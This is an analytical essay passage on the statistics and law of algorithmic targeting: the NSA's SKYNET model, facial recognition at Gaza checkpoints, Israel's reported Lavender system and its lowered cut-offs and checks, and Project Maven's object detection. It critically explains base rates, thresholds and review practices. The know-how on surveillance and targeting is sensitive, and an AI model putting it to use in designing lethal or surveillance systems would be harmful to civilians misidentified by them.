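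The model could use 80 features. The companion presentation, also published by The Intercept, as *SKYNET* (2015), lists behaviour that interested the agency. Analysts asked who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom the traveller called on arrival. They also looked for phones that only received calls, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, phones that were often switched off, overnight trips and visits to airports. These are all proxy features, so an innocent person, such as a travelling salesman with a cheap phone, could show several of them.

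The analysts had only seven known courier phones for testing the model. They trained it on six, checked how the seventh scored, and repeated this until each phone had been left out once. For comparison, they took 100,000 random Pakistani phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier. Their first method averaged the known couriers' features and scored other phones by their closeness to that average. It performed badly, and even with the threshold set so that it missed half of the couriers, it flagged at least 20% of the random phones.

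The next version was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It had a false alarm rate (the agency's term for the false positive rate) of 0.18% at the same 50% miss rate. The analysts then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers whose travel looked "interesting". That reduced the false alarm rate to 0.008%, or about one phone in 12,500.

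### Multiplying the error rate by the population

The slides do not multiply these rates by 55 million. The table uses two guesses for the number of courier phones, because nobody outside the agency knows the true number.

| Version of the model | False alarm rate | Expected false alarms among 55 million phones | Marked phones that are couriers', if 100 exist | Marked phones that are couriers', if 1,000 exist |
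|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| With phones from intelligence reports added | 0.008% | 4,400 | 1.1% | 10% |

Even with the better version, half of the marked phones would have belonged to couriers only if the country had about 8,800 courier phones. It seems unlikely that al-Qaeda's leaders had so many.

Both rates are uncertain because they rest on few cases. Finding four of seven couriers is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 18% and 90%. A false alarm rate of 0.008% among 100,000 phones means eight phones, and chance alone could have made it four or fifteen. The slides also don't show whether the random phones used in training were different from those in the test. If they were the same, the model had already been trained to treat those phones as innocent, and the reported false alarm rate would be too low.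 On another measure, which rewards ranking each held-out courier near the top of the list, the version with extra data did slightly worse than the one without.

The analysts did look at the top of the list, where precision should be highest. Of the 500 phones with the highest scores, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, including six of the top 100. A random sample of 100 phones would have contained 0.13 phones under surveillance on average, so the model did 46 times better than chance. The presentation treats this as a sign that the agency was "on the right track". The other 94 phones in the top 100 were not already under surveillance, though some may still have been correct matches, since the purpose was to find people the agency had missed. Existing surveillance also does not prove that someone is a courier. The Intercept reported that the visible part of the list included people allegedly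 linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's spy agency and somebody described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

### The journalist at the top of the list

Among the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide with his photograph lists his employer and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood.

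Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either. He had interviewed bin Laden more than once, and in 2004 someone left a tape of bin Laden at his office gate. His job required him to go where couriers went and speak to people they might speak to. Letters found in bin Laden's compound suggest that al-Qaeda was comfortable dealing with him as a journalist. Al Jazeera accused the US government of using "questionable techniques" to target its staff. The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain the label.

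The label may not have come from the model alone. Zaidan already had a number in a US database of suspected terrorists, which suggests that an intelligence file on him existed before SKYNET scored his phone. This may make the case more troubling, because an analyst who saw the watch-list entry beside the high score could take each as support for the other, although Zaidan's journalism could explain both. The model correctly identified his phone's movements as similar to a courier's, but none of its features captured the reason for them.

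### A lead or a verdict

*Machine Learning Against Terrorism* (Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci, 2020) makes a general argument against searches of this kind. Known terrorists are few and differ from one another, so a model has little to learn from. Adding features to capture those differences increases both the number of examples the model needs and the chance that some feature, such as shoe size, will separate terrorists from other people by coincidence. SKYNET was highly vulnerable to both problems because it used 80 features and had only seven courier phones to learn from. Watch lists could supply more examples, but they contain many innocent people, whose habits the model would learn as signs of terrorism. By the paper's calculation, even an algorithm with 99.9% accuracy would misjudge 10,000 people in a population of 10 million.

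SKYNET's defenders can accept all of this and reply that the agency never treated the output as conclusive. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that the data scientist Patrick Ball criticised the programme's methods in Ars Technica, while Martin Robbins of The Guardian questioned whether and how its results had informed targeting. The article's own view is that metadata was probably one of several sources available to analysts and commanders. The companion slides support this reading, as they call for a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports, and for checks on whom a suspect met, contacted or shared a handset with.

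The better version of the model could have been very useful for choosing whom to investigate next. If there were 100 courier phones, a random phone had a 1 in 550,000 chance of being one, while a phone the model marked had a chance of about 1 in 89. That is still far too low to justify attacking anyone. The follow-up checks, however, relied largely on the same kind of phone records as the score. A journalist who meets militants, as Zaidan did, would show suspicious contacts and meetings as well as suspicious travel, so these checks could clear a lorry driver more easily than they could clear him.

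No public evidence ties a particular strike to SKYNET, although Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and other leaked documents show that phone data often helped to identify drone targets. Zaidan sued the US government, arguing that SKYNET's classification had put him on a list of people it intended to kill. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted for the purposes of the case that he was on a SKYNET list of potential terrorists, but dismissed his claim because the step from there to a kill list was "mere speculation". He had not alleged that anyone on the SKYNET list had been the target of a strike. The court ruled only that his allegations were insufficient for the case to proceed, and did not decide what the government did with the list.

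Correctly identifying a courier would still not have settled whether that person was a lawful target. Just Security points out that belonging to a suspect network is not enough, and that the ICRC and many governments disagree on questions such as whether a courier's work counts as a combat role. The same analysis notes that civilians rely on the law to know what conduct puts them in danger. A civilian who knows to stay away from a weapons store is unlikely to know that sharing a phone or taking an overnight trip to Lahore may count against them.

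### Facial recognition at Gaza's checkpoints

SKYNET searched for people whose names the NSA did not know. The base-rate effect also applies to facial recognition, although searching for a person whose face is already known looks safer.

In March 2024, The New York Times reported that Israel had been using facial recognition on Palestinians in Gaza without their knowledge or consent, an investigation summarised in The Verge's *Israel quietly rolled out a mass facial recognition program*. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, officers in Unit 8200, the army's main intelligence unit, collected faces from security cameras and videos posted by Hamas. Soldiers also asked Palestinian prisoners to identify people from their communities with links to Hamas. Corsight, a Tel Aviv company, supplied a tool for searching these pictures, and the army put cameras at checkpoints on the main roads people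 used to flee south. Officers also uploaded pictures of known persons to Google Photos, a consumer service that groups pictures by face. According to The Intercept (2024), an anonymous Israeli official said Google Photos worked better than the alternatives and helped to make a "hit list" of alleged participants in the attack.

Facial recognition software first finds the face in a picture. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for any two pictures of the same person. The software compares two templates to produce a similarity score, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. The score is not the probability that the pictures show the same person, because that probability also depends on how many people the system has searched.

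Phones and passport gates use one-to-one comparison, in which software checks a face against the single picture it should match. Most travellers carry their own passports, so most matches are right. A checkpoint with a watchlist searches one-to-many, comparing each passer-by's face with every face on the list.

Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, and the watchlist holds 10,000 faces. Each passer-by is compared with all 10,000, so someone who is not on the list has about a 1% risk of a false match. If 100,000 people pass, about 1,000 of them set off a false alert. If 50 of those people are on the list and the system recognises 45, then about 1,045 people are stopped, and about 96% of them are not on the list. The supplier could still truthfully advertise a false match rate of one in a million, because that rate is per comparison rather than per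 person.

Making the watchlist ten times longer produces nearly ten times as many false alerts. A stricter threshold reduces that number but misses more of the wanted people. The Metropolitan Police's system produced ten false alerts from more than three million faces in London, whereas the hypothetical system would have produced about 30,000. But the police choose where to park their vans and can wait for clear pictures, while the Israeli army also wanted matches from drone footage.

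The errors also fall unevenly. A man who resembles someone on the list may set off an alert at every checkpoint he passes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found in 2019 that many algorithms' false match rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. Algorithms also confuse strangers of the same sex, similar age and same region more easily than strangers picked at random. A false match rate measured on a mixed set of faces may therefore be too low for a system that compares young men in Gaza with a watchlist made up mostly of other young men from Gaza.

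### Poor pictures and wrong arrests

NIST tests many developers' algorithms on the same pictures. In its 2019 results for one-to-many search, which used good, posed portraits, the best algorithms failed to rank the right face first in about 0.1% of searches of a gallery of 12 million. By early 2020, one leading algorithm had an error rate in NIST's tests of 0.1% on police mugshots and 9.3% on pictures of people who were not posing, some with their faces turned away or in shadow. In a 2017 test on video, the top algorithm recognised about 94% of passengers at an airport boarding gate, while leading algorithms recognised between 36% and 87% of people at a sports venue, depending on where the camera stood. The best algorithms have improved since, but they still make more errors on poor pictures than on posed ones.

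Most of these figures count misses. A miss does not itself harm a civilian, but an army that wants to keep finding people in dark or blurred pictures has a reason to lower the threshold, which increases false matches. The legal researcher Emelie Andersin warns in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that poor light, movement and awkward angles, all common in Gaza, make false matches more likely.

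According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza*, Corsight states on its website that its software needs less than half of a face for accurate recognition, and the company's president wrote that it could work from "extreme angles, even from drones, darkness, poor quality". Neither claim includes a false match rate or the size of the watchlist, and without those nobody can estimate how many people the software would wrongly flag. Soldiers told The New York Times that the tool made mistakes with grainy footage and obscured faces, and that it had wrongly identified some people as connected to Hamas.

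The best-documented case is the poet Mosab Abu Toha's. In mid-November 2023, soldiers picked him out at a checkpoint as he travelled towards Egypt with his family, because the system had flagged him as wanted. They held him for two days and, by his account, beat and interrogated him. They then returned him to Gaza without explanation. According to The Intercept, he was never charged. It is unclear from public accounts whether the software confused his face with another man's or recognised him correctly and matched him to an entry that should not have been on the list, an error that better cameras would not prevent.

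Nobody has published a count of the false matches. National Herald's *UK facial recognition rollout linked to Israeli tech used in Gaza* refers to "hundreds of wrongful arrests" and attributes this to the New York Times investigation, but The Verge summarises that investigation as finding mistakes in "some instances". Corsight did not answer Al Jazeera's requests for comment for the UK rollout story in January 2026. Without the number of alerts and the number that proved wrong, outsiders cannot work out the system's precision.

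The army's searches appear to have been very large. In November 2026, The Guardian reported from leaked documents that the army had stored about 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians with Amazon since early 2024 to use Rekognition, the company's image-analysis service. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* (2026) adds that the army compared checkpoint photographs with its databases to flag suspected militants. The Times of Israel's *IDF uploaded millions of photos of Palestinians* notes that it is unclear whether the checkpoint photographs were among those sent to Amazon. Amazon described its meetings with soldiers as "routine customer engagement", and the army told The Guardian that it would not comment on services related to operational needs.

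If an officer searched all 3.5 million pictures for one fighter's face, at a false match rate of one in a million, the software would return three or four false matches on average, whether or not the fighter was in any of them. How much these false matches matter depends on the purpose of the search. The Times of Israel reports that the army also used the service to look for the 251 people whom Hamas and other groups had taken hostage. Someone looking for a hostage can reasonably set a low threshold and check dozens of faces, because a false match mostly wastes an analyst's time. The same threshold would be reckless if a match led straight to an arrest. It would be much more reckless if a match led to a strike, because soldiers at a checkpoint can question and release a man they stopped by mistake, but a drone crew cannot undo a strike.

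### A correct match and a lawful target

Even a perfect face match establishes only who someone is. As the Lieber Institute post points out, it cannot determine whether the law of war protects that person as a civilian or as a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. A person's status has to be judged from something else, such as Lavender's ratings. A face match could then help to find the suspects Lavender flagged.

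At the checkpoints, the accusation came from the watchlist. Some entries were based on what prisoners had told their captors, and a prisoner may be mistaken, frightened or settling a quarrel. Even if the software correctly recognises a man on the list every time he passes, the match doesn't show that the accusation against him is true.

Video of the attack on 7 October is much better evidence, but it also has limits. Suppose a camera filmed a man firing a rifle that day, and a drone's software correctly recognises him four months later. The similarity score would be the same whether he belongs to Hamas's armed wing or was a civilian who joined in for a morning and has done nothing since. If he belongs to the armed wing, the army may attack him. If he was a civilian, he lost his protection from attack only while he was taking part, so Israel could arrest and try him but could not lawfully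 kill him for what he did that morning.

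## Lavender in Gaza: how the cut-off and the checks were lowered

Before a face match can find a suspect, someone or something has to decide who the suspects are. In Gaza, Lavender reportedly did part of that work. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from two investigations. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), published that April, draws on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to produce targets. The Washington Post's investigation, published that December and reprinted by the NZ Herald, draws on documents and on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the army's systems, many of them anonymous.

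The two investigations agree on many points, although they may share some sources. The Guardian's coverage is weaker corroboration than it seems because, as Fortune (2024) noted, +972 had shared its officers' accounts with the paper. The Israeli military rejects the central claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully check those claims without access to the army's systems.

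### How Lavender rates people

According to the officers +972 interviewed, Lavender uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rates almost all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The Post's sources describe the rating as a percentage. Neither investigation offers evidence that the ratings are calibrated, so they may be no more than a ranking.

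Some of the reported features come from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200. The book describes a "target machine" very like Lavender without naming it. It lists signs that could raise a person's rating, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. The Post's sources listed much the same signs for Lavender itself, as well as being named in Hamas files.

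A name in a Hamas file is fairly direct evidence of membership, though the file may list clerks as well as fighters. A change of address is weak evidence, and it became weaker during the war because bombing drove most people from their homes. Moving house then no longer distinguished members from anyone else, but a model trained on peacetime data would still raise the scores of people who moved.

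In early 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200 gave a talk about a tool for "finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology, and identifies its method as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers start with a list of known members and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. The model learns what distinguishes the people on the list from everyone else, and is then used to search for others who share those characteristics.

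A model trained this way estimates how likely a person is to be on the list, which is lower than the chance of being a member because the list is incomplete. A standard correction divides the probability of being on the list by the share of members it includes. If the list covers one member in five, someone with a 16% chance of being on it has an 80% chance of being a member. But if the list actually covers two in five, that person's chance of being a member is 40%.

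The correction also assumes that the members on the list are typical of those missing from it, which is doubtful for Lavender. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked Hamas's junior members before the war, and these were the people the army now wanted to find.

The list itself may have included civilians. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, and trained the system on data about civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He said this would affect far more people than the workers themselves. A model trained to treat a rescue worker's calling habits as a sign of militancy will also give higher ratings to other civilians who make similar calls.

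Human Rights Watch concludes that positive-unlabelled learning is inadequate for informing decisions about who is a lawful target. That seems too sweeping if analysts use the rating only to choose whom to investigate, since the method can produce useful leads from a reasonably accurate list of known militants. The objection is much stronger if the army treats the rating as the decision.

### What the reported 10% error measured

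According to +972, the army at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They found it 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved the general use of its lists.

The sample contained only people Lavender had marked, so the 90% is its precision, the share of marked people whom the checkers judged to be correctly identified. They judged the other 10% to be errors. This differs from a 10% false positive rate, which would mean that Lavender marked 100,000 of every million civilians. The check also could not measure how many fighters the system had missed.

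Sampling error is a minor problem here, and what the staff counted as correct matters more. If they checked 300 people and found 270 correct, the true figure was probably between about 87% and 93%. +972 treats the other 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing, but affiliation with Hamas is much broader than that, since Hamas also governed Gaza and ran its police. If 40 of the 270 "correct" people were police officers or civil defence workers with no military role, only 230 of the 300 would be militants, and the precision would be 77%.

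If the checkers used the same loose definition of an operative as the developers, or the same intelligence files as the model, their sample could not have exposed the problem in the training data. One of +972's sources described the boundary as vague, asking whether someone counts as an operative if he helps Hamas without a salary, or once belonged to it but has since left.

The check apparently tested whether a target belonged to Hamas, but many of the errors that officers described to +972 were cases of mistaken identity. Lavender sometimes marked people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, or who used a phone that had once been his. B. said that most of its mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. In such a case, the rating may be right about the militant, but the bomb still falls on somebody else. A reviewer who confirmed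 from the files that the phone's registered owner belonged to Hamas would have counted the identification as correct.

### Lowering the cut-off

The sample could at best describe the list at the cut-off used that day, and by several accounts the cut-off changed. Unit 8200's head of AI said in his talk that his staff rank the results and then set the cut-off. B. told +972 that commanders constantly shouted for more targets, and that on days when nobody's rating was high enough, the army attacked at a lower cut-off. He said the system marked 37,000 people as potential targets at its peak, which is not the number attacked. The military denies that such a kill list existed.

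B. also described changes in the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broader, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. Broadening the definition is harder to detect afterwards than lowering the cut-off, because a later check would count the people added by a lower cut-off as errors but a police officer added by a broader definition as a correct result. The measured error could therefore fall while the army marked more civilians.

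Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, argues that an army can reset threshold values to expand the category of "target" while the process still looks objective. In an invented example, a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. Lowering the cut-off alone raises the share of fighters the model finds from 50% to 90%, and the share of civilians it wrongly marks from 0.1% to 3%.

| | High cut-off | Low cut-off | Added by lowering it |
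|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters marked | 15,000 | 27,000 | 12,000 |
| Civilians marked | 970 | 29,100 | 28,130 |
| Total marked | 15,970 | 56,100 | 40,130 |
| Civilians as a share of those marked | 6% | 52% | 70% |

The army nearly doubles the number of fighters it finds but marks 30 times as many civilians. Because there are 32 civilians for every fighter, a false positive rate of 3% wrongly marks almost one civilian for every fighter in the population.

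As long as higher scores go with a higher chance of being a fighter, lowering the cut-off adds a group with a larger share of civilians than the old list, because everyone in that group scored below the old cut-off. The new list's average combines this group with the older, more reliable names, which is why the list is 52% civilian even though the added group is 70% civilian.

An army that tested its model at the high cut-off and still relied on that result after lowering the cut-off would expect about 3,400 civilians among the 56,100 people on the longer list, when there would be 29,100. Lavender's 90% accuracy figure could have become outdated in the same way, and none of the officers described a second test at a lower threshold. The estimate of 3,700 wrongly marked people, which is 10% of 37,000, is therefore unreliable. It is more likely too low than too high if the list peaked when the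 threshold was lowest.

Actual thresholds are harder to establish. The National's *Data-driven deaths*, from July 2025, quotes Chris Daniels, an AI specialist and former British officer with Israeli contacts. He said that operators were content with 80%, and might want 95% for a low-value target but accept 60% for a very valuable one. His account is second-hand. It matches what a cost rule would recommend, which is to require more certainty for less valuable targets. The officers who spoke to +972 described nearly the reverse for junior militants, saying that the army lowered both the cut-off and the amount of checking for them. One said that verifying the information was worth an officer's time only if the target was a senior commander.

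### Strikes on homes

The consequences of a wrong rating depended on where the army struck. According to +972, in earlier wars the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. After 7 October it allowed such strikes on any member of Hamas's military wing. Software called Where's Daddy? tracked marked people and alerted an officer when one of them came home. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, though B. said the number changed and at one point fell to five.

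Commanders weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military value of killing the target, a comparison that makes sense only if the target is a fighter. Suppose that each marked person in the invented territory is at home with four relatives and a strike kills everyone inside.

| 100 strikes on people from | Fighters killed | Civilians killed | Civilians killed per fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
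| The high cut-off list | 94 | 406 | 4.3 |
| The low cut-off list | 48 | 452 | 9.4 |
| The group added by lowering the cut-off | 30 | 470 | 15.7 |

In every row, the commander approves each strike expecting it to kill four civilians and one fighter. For the added group, the actual ratio of civilians to fighters killed is almost four times worse. The total number of civilian deaths hardly changes between the rows, because the relatives die whether or not the rating was right. The rows differ in how often there is any military purpose to weigh against those deaths.

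Some strikes hit houses that the target had already left. The full +972 article, which Green Social Thought reposted, describes gaps of hours between an alert and the bombing. One officer knew that a target was at home at 8 p.m., but the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after the target had moved his family elsewhere. Two other families with children were in the building. If one marked person in five has left before the bomb falls, the ratio for the added group rises from 15.7 to 19 civilians per fighter.

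The estimate of how many other people were in the house was also weak. +972's sources said that software took the number of people who lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had apparently left. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house with ten residents was counted as having five. This method is accurate on average only if people leave evenly and nobody moves in, but in Gaza displaced families crowded into the houses that remained. One source described bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

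The Post reports a similar method, described by a soldier whose unit assessed about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts used the phones connected to a nearby mast to estimate how many people remained in a district, then divided that estimate by the usual population. Buildings at 25% occupancy or less appeared in green and could go to a commander for a decision. The formula did not account for dead batteries or children without phones.

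According to UN figures cited by +972, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war, more than half of the total, belonged to 1,340 families. The figures show how often whole households died together, but not how many of the strikes began with a Lavender identification.

The army also lost its best chance of learning its real error rate. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after an assassination whether the target had died and who had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. +972's sources said that, to save time, the army dropped this step for junior militants marked by AI.

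### From two sources to none

The Post reports that before the war, a proposed target could enter the army's target bank only after analysts confirmed a finding with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. For Lavender, a rule required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support each prediction. Two people familiar with the work said the army reduced this to one at the start of the war.

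In some cases the number reportedly fell to zero. A soldier told the Post that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. This person thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime and objected only that "they sometimes cut all the work". The testimony is more credible because it comes from someone who did not oppose using the system.

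One human source could still have caught many mistakes if its errors were independent of Lavender's. An informant who knew the man Lavender had flagged could say that he left Hamas years ago. Someone who only reread the phone records Lavender had used would add little, even though the file would then list a human source.

Checking that the target is male is not corroboration in this sense, because it cannot remove a civilian man from the list. Officers reasoned that the armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list must be a mistake. B. said the check took him about 20 seconds, because he only had to hear whether a voice was male or female, and that he did dozens a day. Suppose that a tenth of the 29,100 civilians on the invented territory's longer list are women. The check correctly removes all 2,910 of them, but 49% of the people left on the list are still civilians.

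The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre, and that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. This does not necessarily conflict with +972's figure of 20 seconds, which applied to junior militants under a rule that required nothing more. The Post's range also covers Gospel, which proposes buildings, and these call for different work. The National also mentions a 20-second review, but one of its experts introduced the figure with "I've heard", so it may have come from +972.

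The staffing figure allows a rough estimate of how long more checking would have taken. Working 12-hour shifts, 300 soldiers could have reviewed 37,000 people for an hour each in about ten days. At five hours each, it would have taken more than seven weeks. The soldiers had other work, and fighters would have moved in the meantime. Still, an hour per person does not look impossible, which bears on whether the legal duty to take feasible precautions required it.

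Senior commanders had little means of noticing that the checks had weakened. Analysts could click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but the daily reports for senior commanders did not distinguish algorithms' findings from people's, according to former officials who spoke to the Post. One of them doubted that even the person who prepared the report knew the difference. A commander who read that a man belonged to Hamas could not tell whether an agent had met him or a model had rated him, and so could not ask for a second source in the cases that most needed one.

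An internal audit found that algorithms for processing Arabic misunderstood important slang. For example, one person said the software could not distinguish conversations about fruit from those in which Hamas members used *batikh*, "watermelon", as code for a bomb.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published their fullest account of Lavender in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. The IDF (2024) calls Lavender a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of terrorist organisations in Gaza. It says that staff regularly update the database and verify its data, that it is not a list of people whom the army may attack, and that a person's presence in it cannot be the sole basis for identifying him as a target. The IDF calls it "completely false" that its systems select targets autonomously or that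 it uses them to strike in breach of international law.

The statement describes three human decisions. A trained intelligence analyst identifies the target under a binding procedure that limits targets to members of organised armed groups, people directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the identification. An operational commander, who is not one of the analysts, decides whether to strike after hearing from other professionals. Each strike requires its own assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm, and the procedures do not permit approval by category. The military says that its tools make analysts better informed and reduce errors.

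In a reply to The Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said that most of its munitions are precision-guided, that its policy on who counts as a lawful target did not change during the war, and that it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians.

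Much of this describes what the rules require, while the officers' complaint is that practice departed from them. Soldiers in one division could have relied on Lavender alone even though the procedure forbids it. But the denial of prediction is a factual claim about the technology, and it is hard to reconcile with the talk by Unit 8200's head of AI, who described rating people by their resemblance to known militants. It is also hard to reconcile with the military's 2025 statement to The National that Lavender is "a rules-based machine" that recommends whom an intelligence officer should look into. Software that recommends some people and not others has a cut-off of some kind, whether or not its makers call it AI.

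Several scholars defend the military's version. Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless* summarises the case made by the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who describe the tools as a very preliminary part of the process, after which more senior intelligence officers and legal advisers examine the recommendations in a target room. Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject a machine's proposal. However, he told the Post that while AI was a game-changer for pace, he did not think it was one for quality.

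Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks both accounts can be true. He takes the military to be describing how it designed the tools and the process, and the officers to be describing what happened under pressure after 7 October. He cites the air force's announcement that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Even on his generous estimate that ten lawyers were on duty at a time, each had less than 17 minutes per target. These figures are good evidence of haste, but they reveal little about Lavender because they cover the days before its lists were reportedly approved and include buildings the army had validated earlier.

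In a published reply, Cox, a former American military lawyer, objects that lawyers need not review every target, and that intelligence and operations staff should work closely together. He also warns against relying on unnamed sources, who may be biased or know only part of the story. +972's sources differ on timing, which gives some reason for caution. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two from the start of the war, which would put much of it before the army approved Lavender's lists. Another said that the lists expanded to tens of thousands of people some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. The officers may have worked in different units, but an outsider cannot tell which account is typical.

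B. offered a different defence, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Grieving analysts may well have made more mistakes than the model, but nobody has published the analysts' error rate. If B. is right, that supports letting the software rank people, but it does not explain why the army lowered the cut-off or removed the second source.

### Accepted confidence or haste

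Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) offer another explanation in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment*, their study of how army cadets use algorithmic advice. They think that the early reports of operators deciding within seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted, as set out in the rules of engagement. They cite only the Washington Post investigation.

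The Post's article only partly supports the first half of this. It reports vetting that lasted between three minutes and five hours, which contradicts the idea that every decision took seconds. But it also reports attacks with no corroboration and periods when it was enough to confirm that the target was male. B. said that check took him 20 seconds.

The evidence for the second half is better. According to the officers, the army approved Lavender's lists knowing about the 10% error, lowered the cut-off when targets ran short and relaxed the two-source rule. In The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, cautioned against jumping to conclusions and said that if things were going wrong, people had set the wrong rules. Critics of the war agree on this point. In +972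 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch calls the army's use of the systems a matter of human decisions.

Suppose the army in the invented territory uses the low cut-off, but careful analysts find and remove 80% of the civilians on the list. That still leaves 5,820 civilians, six times as many as the high cut-off would have marked with no review at all. In this example, careful review cannot make up for a bad threshold, which fits the emphasis Kahn and colleagues put on the confidence levels commanders accepted. The speed of review matters too, because with only the check for men, 26,190 civilians remain, four and a half times as many as after careful review.

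Officers who spoke to +972 describe the brief check as the protocol, adopted after the sample seemed to show that Lavender was usually right, so the speed was not simply the operators' failing. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that a machine-made list and a short deadline can reduce approval to a procedural act, because the reviewer never sees the alternatives. Automation bias may have made this worse, but an officer ordered to check only that a voice is male could approve a civilian without being biased. Downey concludes that the human in the loop is a "convenient fallacy", which may often have been true of the last reviewer but was not true of the people who chose the cut-off and the number of sources.

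The explanation offered by Kahn and colleagues requires commanders to have known the confidence level they were accepting. On the available evidence, they accepted a procedure and a supply of targets without knowing how likely the people on the list were to be fighters. The 90% figure came from one sample at one cut-off under a loose definition, and senior commanders' reports did not show which findings came from an algorithm. Some decisions were also made at much lower ranks. One officer told +972 that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, and that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision.

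## Project Maven: what detecting an object leaves unproved

Lavender works from records about people, whereas the first task of Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI programme, was to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book on the programme by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. In an early demonstration, a startup's model put a white dot on the screen whenever a chosen object appeared. The Pentagon approved the project in April 2017 and had deployed its software in Somalia by the end of that year.

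Google, an early partner, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later built the Maven Smart System, which shows detections alongside other data. From 2022, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to pass possible targets to Ukraine, sometimes 70 in a day and once 267. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that every US combatant command now uses the system, which also supported operations against Iran.

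### How a detector marks up an image

Developers train an object detector, a neural network, on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn a box around each object and given it a label from a fixed list, such as "vehicle" or "person". Given a new picture, the network produces many candidate boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. Several boxes usually cover the same object, so the software keeps the one with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it heavily. It then hides every box that scores below a display threshold. With video, the software repeats this for each frame. The same van may score 0.92 on an open road and 0.55 as it passes under a tree.

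To test a detector, developers compare its boxes with boxes that people drew. Under a common rule, two boxes match if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. From high altitude, a car may be only ten pixels long and five wide, and a box that is four pixels off along the car's length fails. Some boxes that fail the test would therefore not bother an analyst, who can see which car each one marks.

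The display threshold trades missed objects against false alarms. In this invented example, the pictures contain 200 vehicles.

| Display threshold | Vehicles found | Vehicles missed | False boxes | Share of boxes that hold a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 110 | 90 | 5 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 164 | 36 | 40 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 184 | 16 | 120 | 61% |

With the threshold at 0.8, an analyst sees few false detections but misses 90 vehicles. An empty road looks the same on the screen as a road with a van that scored 0.7. At 0.3, the analyst misses few vehicles but has to dismiss 120 rocks, sheds and shadows, and may start dismissing real vehicles too.

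### What "vehicle, 92%" leaves open

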